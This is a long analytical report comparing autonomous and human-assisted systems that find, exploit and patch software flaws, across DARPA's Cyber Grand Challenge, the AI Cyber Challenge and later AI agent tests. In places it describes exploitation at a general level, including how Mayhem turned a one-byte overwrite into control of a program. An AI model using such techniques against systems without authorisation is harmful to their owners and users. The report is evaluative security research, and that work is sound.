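Price and colleagues also report a system that at least twice replaced a working attack with a random guess, which then failed. Faults like these make the results a poor guide to the underlying techniques at their best, but the results are still fair evidence of how well the systems worked alone, since a system without human help has to cope with its own bugs.

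### What doing nothing was worth

fuzyll calculates that an idle system would have scored 258,500, and Team Shellphish puts the figure at 255,678. fuzyll assumes that such a system would have lost points on a program only in rounds when somebody's attack on that program succeeded. Team Shellphish assumes that it would have lost points in every round after the first success. On either figure, it would have beaten Mechanical Phish and every system below it.

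Both calculations may overstate the value of doing nothing. A system might have held back an attack because all its real rivals had patched the flaw, but that attack would have worked on an idle system. Team Shellphish thinks this was rare, since Mayhem patched only 10 programs and so remained open to most attacks.

If all seven systems had done nothing, each would have scored about 284,400, which is more than Mayhem's winning score. A successful attack lowers a rival's score, so the low totals don't mean that the systems had no skill. But each total mixes a system's own ability with the weakness of its opponents. The qualifier had less of this problem because the organisers tested every program with their own attacks. They dropped those attacks for the final because they expected them to stop working once the systems had replaced the programs.

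fuzyll defends the design of the game and says that the high score for doing nothing shows how hard the task was and how incomplete the systems were. That is reasonable, since better attackers would have made idleness expensive. Price and colleagues concede that the organisers' own attacks might have given teams more reason to defend their programs and shown more of what the patches could do.

Patching every program was a costly mistake. Shellphish chose this strategy shortly before the final because it expected rivals to exploit about 70% of the programs, roughly the share that systems had crashed in the qualifier. The actual share was 24%, since controlling a program is much harder than crashing it. Team Shellphish recalculated its score under other strategies:

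| Mechanical Phish's strategy | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Patch everything (what it did) | 254,452 | Third |
| Never patch | 267,065 | Second |
| Patch only after launching its own attack | 271,506 | First |

These calculations are rough because they assume the other teams would have behaved the same way. But Davidson's figures support the same conclusion. Mechanical Phish lost 25,308 points by defending programs that nobody broke into and gained 13,162 by defending the others. Only Mayhem and Xandra gained more from defending than they lost.

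Mayhem patched sparingly largely because its builders chose that approach. The team's captain, Alex Rebert, says in the podcast that Mayhem patched a program when it detected a possible attack, or when it found a flaw so quickly that rivals would probably find it too. It also sent rivals inputs that crashed their programs without taking control, to provoke unnecessary patches. Judging when a patch is worth the disruption is also useful outside a contest, but the final probably exaggerated its importance, because one round of downtime was about 6% of an average program's time in play.

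The scores were also close enough for measurement errors to matter. Only 12.5% separated first place from last. Team Shellphish found that the systems' availability scores differed by up to 1.6 percentage points in a program's first round, before anyone could have patched it. The team calculated that such errors could have changed the order from second place to sixth, but that Mayhem would still have won. The final is therefore good evidence that Mayhem was strong while it worked, but weak evidence for the ranking of the next five systems.

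### What DARPA said the final had proved

In DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), Walker called the result "clear proof of principle that machine-speed, scalable cyber defense is indeed possible". He compared it to the Wright brothers' first flight, which did not go far. He told The Register (2016) that the contest, which took three years and $55 million to set up, was the first stage of a process that might last a decade.

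The best support for the claim about speed comes from programs that recreated famous flaws, which Dark Reading's *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* calls one of the highlights of the event. Davidson says systems found and patched versions of three of these flaws in under five minutes: Heartbleed, the flaw behind the Slammer worm, and a flaw in the mail program sendmail. According to DARPA, the real Heartbleed had gone unnoticed for nearly two and a half years. But Davidson also says the systems "missed many vulnerabilities". They proved no vulnerabilities in 62 of the 82 programs.

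The simplified operating system, DECREE, accounts for part of their success. Symbolic execution needs a model of everything a program can ask the operating system to do, and DECREE had only seven such functions and no stored files. Team Shellphish thought DECREE did more than anything else to make the contest possible with the technology of the time. After the final, Mechanical Phish could handle ordinary Linux programs only if they used very few operating system functions.

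The programs were also unusually easy to rewrite. In the qualifier, most were small, none needed outside libraries, and few contained code meant to hide how they worked. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues doubted that their patching method would work well on large, complex software such as word processors or browsers.

DARPA also gave the systems a steady supply of realistic inputs. According to GrammaTech's *The Cyber Grand Challenge*, the systems could record the organisers' test requests from the network and use them as starting inputs for their fuzzers. A company that sells software for customers to run on their own computers would see much less of how they use it.

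There was already some evidence that part of the technology worked on real software. Brumley reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran an earlier version of Mayhem on 37,391 programs from Debian, a version of Linux. It found 13,875 new bugs at about 28 cents each, and 250 of its attacks could have given an intruder a command line. The researchers tested only whether Mayhem could find and exploit flaws, so the results don't show that a machine could patch such programs and keep them running without help.

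## What did the machines achieve alone in 2024 and 2025?

In the scored round of 2025, seven systems working without human help together found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found about 25 real flaws that nobody had planted. In the semifinal a year earlier, about 40 systems had found a combined 22 of 59 planted flaws and patched 15. Each system on its own found and patched far fewer. Three of the seven finalists stopped working during the 2025 round and a fourth lost most of its patch points to a bug, so the final ranking reflects reliability as well as how well the systems found and patched flaws.

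### The 2024 semifinal

Programme manager Carney's award-ceremony slides, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, give semifinal success rates of 37% for finding planted flaws and 25% for patching them. A patch took two hours on average. According to DARPA, the systems found flaws in all five projects and patched some in four, with 11 patches for C programs and four for Java. The bar for finishing in the top seven seems to have been low, since AIxCC's results dashboard mentions only that a team had to find more than one flaw, in more than one class. lkmidas recalls that 42-b3yond-6ug was the only team to find a flaw in the Linux kernel. Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, found and patched a real flaw in SQLite. The team's *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3* explains that the program crashed when a user named a search setting without giving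 its value, because it looked for the value anyway.

### The 2025 final

The scored round lasted 142.7 hours, and the organisers released its 48 scored challenges in seven phases. Of the 63 planted flaws, 40 were in C programs and 23 in Java. Eight challenges had no planted flaw, so systems could score on them only by finding real ones.

DARPA's later correction from 70 planted flaws to 63 raised both success rates, but the numbers found and patched did not change.

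| | Semifinal | Final, first announced | Final, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 70 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (77%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (61%) | 43 (68%) |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |

Early news reports, such as The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025), used the 77% figure. DARPA's corrected announcement wrongly states that the systems patched 68% "of the vulnerabilities identified". They patched 43 of the 54 vulnerabilities they identified, or 80%. The 68% is the share of all 63 planted vulnerabilities.

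No single system found all 54 flaws. Atlantis had the most accepted proofs of vulnerability, 43, including real flaws as well as planted ones. It had 31 accepted patches. Trail of Bits reports that its system found 28 flaws and patched 19. Even the best system, run alone, would therefore have achieved much less than the headline rates suggest.

The rise from 37% to 86% also overstates how much the systems improved in a year. lkmidas says the semifinal budgets were hundreds of times smaller, and recalls that each challenge lasted four hours, compared with six or 12 in the final. The semifinal systems also had to identify the code change that introduced each flaw. After the semifinal, DARPA dropped the Linux kernel, on which nearly every team had failed. But the improvement is more impressive in one respect, because the semifinal total combined the work of about 40 systems and the final total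 only seven.

Triggering some of the flaws required understanding the code. For one in PDFBox, a system had to build a valid PDF with an embedded form in another format. Another was reachable only through compressed data. Random changes to an input almost never produce such files, and Zhang and colleagues credit language models with working out the formats from the source code. In shadowsocks-libev, a network tool, the organisers had planted the same mistake at five places in one long function. Three systems patched copies they had never triggered, and some of these systems had apparently recognised the pattern.

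Nine planted flaws went unfound. Two were in curl, a program for transferring data. Triggering them required input that had gone through encryption or similar exact arithmetic, which the language models kept getting wrong. Four were in PDFBox, apparently among six planted flaws behind one harness, all of which made the program hang or run out of memory. An easy flaw kept hanging the program before the fuzzers could reach the deeper ones. A person would probably have fixed the easy flaw first and then kept searching, but no system tried this.

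The systems found another 11 flaws but failed to patch them. Seven of these were probably the planted flaws in Apache POI, which several systems detected and none repaired. Atlantis, the strongest patcher overall, was not working on any of the POI challenges.

The systems were less impressive at judging bug reports. The organisers sent out 13, eight true and five false. 42-b3yond-6ug's system did best, with 10 right, but a system that accepted every report would have got eight right. Atlantis and Trail of Bits' Buttercup accepted a report only when it matched a proof they already had and never rejected one, so they could not score on the false reports.

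### Time and cost

The 45-minute average covers only the patches that systems submitted, so the flaws they never fixed do not raise it. It is also unclear whether DARPA measured the time from the start of the challenge or from when a system found the flaw. Most teams' systems still worked quickly, making most of their submissions in the first quarter of the time allowed, and two systems scored within five minutes of receiving a task. Shellphish's system, however, waited at least an hour before submitting patches.

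DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per competition task. It compared this with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay people for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. But in Carney's slides, a task is one successful proof, patch, bug-report assessment or bundle, so finding a flaw, patching it and linking the two would count as three tasks.

The $152 average also seems to include many duplicates. At that price, the $359,000 that the seven teams spent on computing and language models would pay for about 2,360 successes. Zhang and colleagues' accuracy figures, which leave out duplicates, imply only about 430 correct submissions, or roughly $830 each. Lacrosse's system alone produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw before it crashed.

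Each team's spending per accepted patch, including all spending on finding flaws, is a more useful figure. It was about $1,600 for Theori, $2,100 for Trail of Bits and $3,300 for Team Atlanta. These figures exclude the engineers' pay during two years of development, which was probably a far larger expense.

Money does not seem to have limited most systems. Team Atlanta used 87% of its $85,000 computing budget and 59% of its $50,000 model budget, but five of the seven teams spent less than a quarter of their model budgets.

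### Counting the real flaws

DARPA announced in August 2025 that the systems had found 18 real flaws, six in C programs and 12 in Java, and had patched 11. According to Carney's slides, all 11 patches were for Java programs, and the systems had no proof of the flaw for three of them. Maintainers found and fixed one of the C flaws at about the same time as the systems found it.

Zhang and colleagues count 25 distinct flaws (10 in C and 15 in Java) in ten projects. By their count, the systems patched 12, which lowers the share of real flaws patched from 61% to 48%. Woeste gives a third number, the 27 possible flaws that security engineers reproduced after the competition.

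The three counts probably differ because they date from different stages. DARPA announced 18 while it was still disclosing the flaws to maintainers, and the list of 27 may have included some flaws twice. The count of 25 is the best available because Zhang and colleagues had the organisers' full database and counted distinct flaws.

These flaws are the best evidence that the systems could find more than the bugs the organisers had planted. Nobody had written these flaws for the contest, so the systems could not have found them by recognising signs that a bug had been planted. Every team's system found at least one, including Lacrosse's, which scored only 9.6 points.

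Most of these zero-days were less dangerous than the term suggests. At least 10 of the 15 Java flaws made a program run out of memory or call itself too many times. An attacker could use such a flaw to crash a service but could rarely take it over. The C flaws included more serious ones, such as buffer overflows in curl and Wireshark, which resemble the overlong name in the clinic's booking program. But four of the ten C flaws were arithmetic overflows, where a number grows too large for its storage, and these are often harmless.

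### Why the scores differ so much

Team Atlanta won by a wide margin, with nearly 80% more points than Trail of Bits.

| Team | Final score | Points for proofs | Points for patches | Main problem during the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 79.6 | 171.0 | Not working on the POI challenges |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 52.4 | 100.9 | No activity after the third phase |
| Theori | 210.7 | 54.3 | 101.6 | No activity after the fourth phase |
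| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 52.3 | 68.8 | Bursts of wrong patches |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 47.8 | 54.3 | A configuration fault |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 70.1 | 14.2 | A bug in submitting patches |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.5 | 4.9 | Crashed after running out of resources |

The rest of each score came from bundles and bug-report assessments. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of Team Atlanta's lead to the later phases, when its closest rivals had stopped. They also estimate that a reliable system using only standard techniques would have finished in the top three.

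The breakdowns account for much of Team Atlanta's winning margin, but it would probably have won without them. The organisers released only nine of the 63 planted flaws after the third phase. Trail of Bits would have earned about 120 points by answering all nine immediately and perfectly, including the related bug reports, but it finished 173 points behind. Real flaws could have added a few more points.

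Software faults could easily have changed the order below first place. 42-b3yond-6ug's system earned more points for proofs than any system except Atlantis, but its faulty patch submitter left it with only 25 points for patches and bundles combined. Trail of Bits earned 166 in those two categories. If 42-b3yond-6ug had earned as many, it would have had about 246 points in total and finished second instead of sixth.

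Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing the teams on Java, because the organisers released all but one of the planted Java flaws in the first two phases, when most systems were still running. Team Atlanta led Theori by 15% on Java challenges (122.1 points to 106.3), compared with 86% over the whole round. Theori earned more points for Java proofs than any other team. The comparison is still unfair to Team Atlanta, since seven of the 23 planted Java flaws were in POI.

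Team Atlanta had made reliability its first priority. Atlantis contained three bug-finding systems: one for C, one for Java and a more cautious one that handled both. They shared as little as possible, so that if one failed, the others could continue. Shellphish instead coordinated 53 components, which gave it the widest range of techniques. Zhang and colleagues think it over-engineered its system at the expense of reliability.

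Many of the smaller failures came from storage, testing and time limits rather than from trouble understanding code. Wireshark's 47 harnesses took up 455 megabytes each, which could fill a machine's disk or memory. One flaw in systemd, a set of basic Linux programs, caused a crash only on the second run, so systems that tested a proof only once discarded correct proofs. Atlantis allowed 30 minutes to patch each flaw, and building Wireshark used up most of that time. An engineer could have bought a larger disk or raised the time limit within minutes.

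The scores therefore reflect both how well a system found and fixed flaws and how well it ran for six days without repair. That is reasonable for a test of autonomy, because a system that needs an engineer on the third day isn't working alone. The totals are useful to a company choosing a system to leave unattended, but they are a poor guide to which team had the best techniques. Carney made a similar point in a DARPA podcast, calling the scoreboard an accurate reflection of performance but "not an accurate representation of their potential". A researcher choosing a method to build on would learn more from the Java results.

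### How many patches were right

Patch accuracy is the number of patches the organisers accepted divided by the number they counted as either right or wrong. It ranged from 23% to 100%.

| Team | Patches counted | Accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shellphish | 11 | 11 | 100% |
| Team Atlanta | 37 | 31 | 83.8% |
| Trail of Bits | 24 | 19 | 79.2% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 4 | 3 | 75.0% |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 1 | 33.3% |
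| Theori | 63 | 20 | 31.7% |
| Fuzzing Brain | 60 | 14 | 23.3% |

Across the seven teams, the organisers accepted 99 of 202 patches, or 49%. Without two of those teams, Theori and Fuzzing Brain, the rate would have been 82%.

Accurate systems did not always make many repairs. Theori's system had nearly twice as many accepted patches as Shellphish's, which fuzzed each patched program for five minutes to see whether it still crashed. This probably helped Shellphish's accuracy. The other accurate systems also tended to test a patch against several proofs or have a language model review it. These checks take time, which lowered a team's score, but they would save a maintainer work.

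Patches that failed the tests of normal behaviour did not affect the accuracy percentages, so Shellphish could score 100% even if some of its patches broke something. A second sound repair of the same flaw usually counted as wrong, so Theori's low percentage may partly reflect duplicates.

It is also hard to know how many of the accepted patches were good repairs. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on using language models to repair flaws, reports that the organisers checked patches by hand after the competition. This probably caught the crudest ones, but a reviewer may need to know a project well to notice that a patch has changed something subtle. Zhang and colleagues still call automated patch accuracy an open challenge.

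Newer models have not solved this problem. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models of mid-2026 to repair six serious real flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack and introduced no wrong behaviour, and few patches met that standard. Some passed the tests without fixing the root cause. The task was deliberately hard, with complex flaws and sometimes incomplete or incorrect information, so the models would probably do better on simpler flaws like many of those in the AIxCC final.

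### What the systems have found since

After the final, DARPA offered the seven teams another $1.4 million to use their systems on important software, with up to $10,000 per project and $200,000 per team. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects by the time the scheme ended in March 2026. The projects included Android, Linux, SQLite and Redis, a widely used data store.

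Three teams have also reported their own totals, which probably overlap with the 83. FuzzingBrain's *Impact at a Glance* lists 62 flaws in 26 projects, of which maintainers have confirmed 43 and patched 36. Woeste reports that Team Atlanta found 25 in 16 projects, with nine fixed and eight more confirmed. 42-b3yond-6ug found 12 in the Linux kernel and related components, and ten in other programs. These results are better evidence of practical value than finding planted flaws, especially where maintainers thought a flaw was worth fixing. But they don't show how well the machines patch, because they don't separate machine-written patches from those the maintainers wrote.

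People were involved in all this work, mostly before and after the systems ran. Under DARPA's scheme, teams proposed which software to examine, and DARPA reviewed the proposals and followed the teams' contact with maintainers. Woeste says OSTIF and the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, intend to keep acting as "human connectors", checking reports and patches before maintainers see them.

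*OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a local version of Atlantis, which originally needed more than 20 cloud machines and 42 terabytes of storage. The user still chooses a project and sets limits on processing power, memory and model spending, and can also point the system to a recent code change or a suspected bug. After three commands, it runs by itself until it reaches a time limit or somebody stops it. It found ten previously unknown bugs this way, three of them of high severity.

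DARPA locked the teams out of their systems during the competition, but the teams had access during these later runs. An engineer could restart a crashed system, give it more memory or try again with different settings, and the published totals do not show how often this happened. The later finds therefore show that the systems are useful on ordinary software, but the 2025 final remains the better test of what they can do unattended.

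The final is already a poor guide to what current models can find, because the finalists relied on older models such as GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, from November 2026, describes a single run of an autonomous pipeline that confirmed 948 flaws in Linux, each of which could let someone with an ordinary account gain greater control of the computer. The pipeline also generated patches for them, and the models cost $1.2 million in total, or about $1,270 per flaw. No outside organiser was there to keep OpenAI's engineers away from the run, so the result is stronger evidence of ability than of autonomy.

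## How do people, and machines with human help, do on the same tasks?

In August 2016, Mayhem finished last of 15 in a contest against some of the world's best hacking teams, although it was ahead of a few of them for part of the game. Researchers then paid people with no training to help Mechanical Phish explore CGC programs, and the number of programs it crashed rose from 36 to 56 out of 85. In the closest comparison for AIxCC, researchers gave ordinary tools, without human helpers, information that the finalists' systems had to work out. Each tool found or fixed about half of the planted flaws.

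### Mayhem against human teams

The organisers of the DEF CON capture-the-flag contest announced in 2015 that the winner of CGC would play in their next final. Legitimate Business Syndicate's *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016) explains that the organisers replaced their usual format with CGC's to make this possible. All the programs ran on DECREE. Every team downloaded them and submitted patches and proofs of vulnerability through the same interface, though people had a more convenient version of it.

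Play began the day after the CGC final and lasted about 48 hours. DARPA quoted Mike Walker's prediction that any finish "save last place would be shocking", because the other competitors were masters on their home turf. He was right about the result:

| Place | Team | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | PPP | 113,555 |
| 2 | b1o0p | 98,891 |
| 3 | DEFKOR | 97,468 |
| 10 | Shellphish | 78,044 |
| 13 | !SpamAndHex | 73,993 |
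| 15 | Mayhem | 72,047 |

Mayhem finished 1,321 points behind the team in 14th place, a gap of less than 2%. It scored 63% as many points as the winner, but that figure probably overstates how well it did, because under CGC's scoring it may have earned some points for programs it left alone.

Brumley, whose company built Mayhem, says it was beating some teams on two of the three days. Mayhem's team captain, Alex Rebert, remembers it being second or third from last during the main part of the game. The standings during the weekend were unreliable, though, because the scoring software failed to rerun proofs of vulnerability in later rounds, although the organisers had told some teams it would. The organisers corrected the scores afterwards.

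Mayhem was not fully autonomous during play either. In Vamosi's podcast *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?*, a member of both the Mayhem and PPP teams says the organisers loosened the rules to let some people work on Mayhem's team. For much of the game, these people only made sure Mayhem ran smoothly, but they had to do more to deal with one fault.

Both contests gave teams a record of the network traffic reaching their programs, including rivals' attacks, which a team could study and reuse. The DEF CON records swapped the sender and receiver, so an attack by PPP on Mayhem looked like an attack by Mayhem on PPP. Human players noticed the mistake and reversed the labels. Mayhem could not use the records because its builders had not designed it to look for errors in the game's data. Rebert spent much of one night fixing this, and Mayhem then found a few more crashes. A day or two earlier,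 DARPA had refused even to reboot the same machine.

The fault arose because CGC's organisers kept details of their infrastructure secret for fear of leaks, so the DEF CON organisers had to write a separate version meant to work the same way. According to Vamosi's guests, there was little chance to test it with Mayhem. One guest, who had worked on both teams, says he still doesn't know how Mayhem would have done if everything had worked.

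The DEF CON contest's choice of programs also favoured people. The CGC final had 82 programs, many of them fairly easy, and lasted nine hours. The DEF CON contest had at most about a dozen, all very hard, and lasted two days. A machine's main advantage is working on many programs at once, which helps little against a team of experts with hours to spend on each one.

Mayhem did beat the experts on at least one flaw. PPP had found a way to write a single zero byte just outside the memory a program had set aside. This crashed the program, but the team couldn't see an easy way to take control of it. While George Hotz, one of PPP's best-known members, was still working on the problem, Mayhem attacked PPP through the same flaw. Its attack changed the last byte of a stored address, so the program later restored the wrong values to its variables. This let Mayhem attack the program again in a different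 way and take control. Brumley attributes this to the machine's precision in tracking branches and program states too complicated for a person to follow.

The contestants also used each other's work, which makes the scores harder to interpret. The organisers published every team's patches, and PPP sometimes copied Mayhem's, as did other teams. Human teams often hide a backdoor in a patch to catch anyone who copies it, but PPP knew how Mayhem worked and was confident it wouldn't do this. PPP had also written its own analysis tools and a small fuzzer for the contest.

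The contest pitted teams of experts with tools against a machine that a few people looked after. It is good evidence that the experts were better at a small number of hard programs over two days, but it doesn't show how much of the gap came from the machine's abilities and how much from the faulty traffic records. It is also unclear how much computing power each side used.

### Shellphish and its machine

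Shellphish was the only team to qualify for both contests, so it could use Mechanical Phish alongside its human members. The system recorded what they typed into a program while looking for flaws, and used it as starting inputs for its own search. These inputs often let it reach parts deep in a program that it could not have explored alone. By the team's own account, more than half of the vulnerabilities that people and machine found together came from Mechanical Phish building on human input.

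The team's tenth place is weak evidence of how much the machine helped. Shellphish finished 5,997 points ahead of Mayhem, but it had a different system and strong hackers who might have done as well without that system. Rebert says that with mixed teams in general, it is hard to tell whether they do well because of the people or the system.

### Helpers with no training

Some of Shellphish's members then addressed this problem by running one system on the same set of programs with and without human help (Shoshitaishvili, Salls and colleagues, 2017, *Rise of the HaCRS*). They called the system with human help a human-assisted cyber reasoning system, or HaCRS.

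The paper describes any such system by who does three jobs: choosing the tasks, carrying them out and deciding which results are useful. When a hacker uses a fuzzer, the hacker chooses the tasks and judges the results. In CGC, the machine did all three jobs. In the experiment, Mechanical Phish still chose the tasks and judged the results, but it could assign some of the tasks to people.

Just over 300 of the helpers were workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, who needed no knowledge of computer science. Five others were computer science students who had not studied program analysis. They worked on 23 of the programs.

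The helpers were asked to make a program do something new, not to find flaws in it. Each saw a short description of the program, examples of earlier sessions with it and a window to type in. A score showed how much unexplored code they had reached. The system suggested words to try and listed messages that the program contained but had not yet displayed. The researchers illustrate this with a rock-paper-scissors game in which one of these messages is "YOU WIN!!!" Most people can work out how to get that message, but a fuzzer has no information that the game can be won.

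The fuzzer then made thousands of variations on what the helpers had typed. For example, a helper might book an appointment in the clinic's booking program and then move it to another day. The fuzzer could repeat that session with a much longer name and crash a part of the program that random letters would never have reached.

| Who or what worked on the programs | Programs crashed, out of 85 | Median share of code reached |
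|---|---|---|
| Online workers alone | 0 | 47% |
| Online workers and students | 1 | 47% |
| Fuzzer alone | 28 | 43% |
| Fuzzer and symbolic execution | 36 | 45% |
| Fuzzer and people | 48 | 52% |
| Fuzzer, symbolic execution and people | 56 | 53% |

The fourth row shows Mechanical Phish's normal way of finding crashes. Adding people to it raised the number of crashed programs by 20, or 55%. On their own, people reached slightly more code than the machine but found only one flaw that caused a crash, which students triggered by creating a variable with a blank name. The benefit therefore came from combining the two, with people finding ways into a program and the fuzzer then causing the crashes.

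People also helped the fuzzer more than symbolic execution did. Symbolic execution added eight programs to the fuzzer's 28, people added 20, and both together added 28. Since the combined gain equals the sum of the separate gains, people and symbolic execution seem to have helped mostly with different programs.

In a program that takes pizza orders, a customer has to choose the crust, then the cheese, then the toppings. The human helpers reached 52% of its code, and the automatic methods reached 19%. Another program stored song lyrics and rejected certain words, and it could overflow if somebody entered enough near-misspellings of those words. It displayed a gloomy message when it started, which prompted the helpers to type words that were on the banned list, while symbolic execution produced gibberish. The researchers then ran the fuzzer for an hour from each set of inputs, and it found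 the flaw only with the helpers' inputs.

All 20 extra programs were among the 75 whose actions the researchers had judged meaningful to a person, such as playing chess or storing recipes. Of the other ten, which did things like compressing data, the full combination crashed five, the same number as the machine alone.

The workers' fees came to about $2,000 for all the experiments, or at most $100 for each extra program. This doesn't include the students' time or the work of building the interface. The researchers saved money by storing the workers' answers and reusing them when the same request came up again.

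This comparison isolates the effect of human help much better than the DEF CON contest does, because the software and the programs stayed the same. It probably still overstates what people would have added in the CGC final. The researchers selected the 85 programs from about 250 because a person could communicate with them in text, and they started the unaided fuzzer from a single word, "fuzz". In the final, the organisers' test requests already gave the systems some of what the helpers provided.

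People were also an extra resource, and the experiment did not compare their help with $2,000 worth of additional computing. It also counted only crashes. In the final, Mechanical Phish had failed to turn most of its promising crashes into attacks, so more crashes might not have earned it many more points. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues suggest that people could also help check automatic patches, but they did not test this.

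Later systems used language models for much of the helpers' work. Zhang and colleagues report that six of the seven AIxCC finalists used a model to write starting inputs for their fuzzers, for example when a fuzzer could not get past a check in the code. The gain from untrained helpers in 2017 is therefore a poor guide to how much such people would add to a system today.

### DARPA's programme for people and machines

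After CGC, DARPA (2018) announced Computers and Humans Exploring Software Security (CHESS), a research programme in which people and machines would work together to find and fix zero-days. DARPA argued that automatic tools could handle only a few kinds of flaw without people, because they missed the meaning and context of what software does. Experts could supply that understanding, but needed hundreds or thousands of hours for each flaw.

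DOT&E's *CHESS*, a summary from the Pentagon's testing office, adds that the tools had to work with people of varying skill, including some who had never hacked anything, which is close to the idea behind HaCRS. The programme also needed a way to judge these combinations of people and tools, the difficulty Rebert had pointed out. *ACES Phase 1 Report* describes a collection of test programs for evaluating the whole CHESS system and identifying its more useful approaches.

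### A fuzzer pointed at the right harness

To assess how hard each of the 63 flaws planted for AIxCC was, Zhang and colleagues tested three ordinary tools, one for finding flaws and two for repairing them, under much easier conditions than the competition's.

The researchers looked for flaws with the ordinary fuzzer from a published version of Atlantis. They ran it only on harnesses that led to a planted flaw, and gave each harness 16 processor cores for up to six hours in each of three runs.

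The fuzzer found 34 of the 63 flaws. Trail of Bits' system, which finished second in the competition, found 28. The seven finalists together found 54, including 22 that the fuzzer missed, so the fuzzer must have found two that no finalist did.

It found 30 of 40 flaws in C programs but only four of 23 in Java programs. The Java programs often needed carefully structured inputs, and many of their flaws made the program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle badly. The organisers had also deliberately made many of the C flaws easy to find. In Wireshark, for example, they mainly wanted to test whether systems could repair flaws and tell them apart.

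Choosing the right harness for the fuzzer helped a great deal, even though nobody intervened while it ran. A system that gave each of Wireshark's 47 harnesses 16 cores for six hours would use about 4,500 core-hours on a single challenge. The researchers used 8,906 core-hours for their entire fuzzing experiment, including all three runs. The finalists also had to share their machines among several challenges at once, recognize when two crashes had the same cause, and keep running for six days.

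The fuzzer's score therefore can't show that a simple system would have beaten Trail of Bits, but it does show that old techniques could find many of the planted flaws once somebody knew where to look. Much of the finalists' difficulty was in searching everywhere and keeping their systems running.

The 22 flaws that only the finalists found are the better measure of what their newer methods added. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of these flaws to language models. Their clearest evidence is that Fuzzing Brain's system found several of them using only basic fuzzing and language models.

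### Two repair agents given the crash

The two repair tools were Claude Code and a small security tool that Team Atlanta had included in Atlantis. Both are agents, programs that let a language model use tools and work in several steps. The researchers gave them the crash for each planted flaw, so the agents didn't have to find the flaws themselves.

Claude Code correctly repaired 33 of the 63 flaws and the smaller agent 31. Between them they repaired 36, compared with 43 for the seven finalists together:

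| | At least one finalist fixed it | No finalist fixed it |
|---|---|---|
| At least one agent fixed it | 27 | 9 |
| Neither agent fixed it | 16 | 11 |

The nine flaws that only the agents fixed show some of what the finalists' systems lost by working alone. Most of these systems contained similar repair agents, so Zhang and colleagues doubt that they lacked the ability to fix the flaws. In some cases, a system had probably never triggered the flaw, so it never tried to repair it. In others, it may have had too many crashes to handle or may have already stopped working.

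The smaller agent repaired one Wireshark flaw in the laboratory, where the researchers supplied the crash and let it work. In the competition, as part of Atlantis, the same agent hit a 30-minute limit and failed to repair the flaw. Team Atlanta had set that limit so that its system could handle dozens of challenges without anyone there to set priorities.

Three of the other flaws in this group were in Apache POI, where no finalist repaired any flaws. Even with help, the agents fixed only three of its seven planted flaws.

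The 16 flaws that only the finalists fixed show that their systems were more than a basic agent with a search tool. In some of these cases, the basic agents stopped the crash but left part of the flaw in place or changed what the program did. In Mongoose, a small web server, the build used a single file that combined many others. The crash logs listed the original files, so the agents edited those and left the combined file unrepaired. At least one finalist repaired the combined file.

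The results on these two groups of flaws aren't a fair measure of which side was better at repairs. The finalists had seven different systems and could use newer models than the agents did. The agents had three attempts at each flaw and didn't lose points for delay. The difference in cost is also misleading, because the finalists' figures include finding the flaws, which the agents didn't have to do. Model use for the repair experiment cost $341 in total, or less than $10 for each flaw the agents fixed, whereas the leading finalists spent thousands of dollars per accepted patch.

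The agents' conditions may be more realistic for a maintainer, since someone who receives a bug report with a working crash already has what the researchers supplied. The fuzzer's conditions are less realistic because a maintainer rarely knows in advance which of 47 harnesses leads to an undiscovered flaw.

After the agents finished, they also needed people to read their patches and weed out the many wrong ones that had passed the automatic tests. A maintainer using such a tool would have to do the same.

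## How do recent tests of AI agents control and measure human help?

Few recent tests of AI agents kept people out as strictly as DARPA did. The most direct measurement of human help comes from a university hacking contest, where one agent scored 4,900 points alone and 5,700 after its developers helped with tasks it had failed. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models broke into a hardened test network without human steering in every completed run, although a setup error gave them a better start than planned. A newer agent found more flaws in AIxCC challenges than the 2025 winner, but in a later rerun that did not follow the final's rules.

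*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey of research papers on security agents, found fully autonomous operation in 95% of the papers. A person took part in the agent's work ("in the loop") in 5% and supervised it ("on the loop") in 8%. Some papers used more than one arrangement. These labels describe how an agent is supposed to work, and don't show that people stayed out of a particular run.

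Earlier benchmarks measured help given before a run by splitting each task into smaller steps and scoring agents with and without that guidance. Some newer studies also cover help given during a run.

### An agent alone, then with hints

For *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), Tang, Janis and colleagues held a 24-hour contest on a university campus, with 95 participants and 17 new challenges worth 7,700 points. Of the participants, 41 joined the study and could use CTFriend, a chat assistant that ran on Anthropic's Claude models and recorded every exchange. The researchers also gave the challenges to four agents, testing each with three Claude models, for 12 combinations. An agent had up to three attempts at each challenge, with a spending limit on each attempt.

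The best agent, a proprietary security assistant, solved 12 challenges in about four hours of running time. Its 4,900 points would have put it second among the human teams. Its score depended heavily on the model, dropping to 1,100 points with the weakest of the three models.

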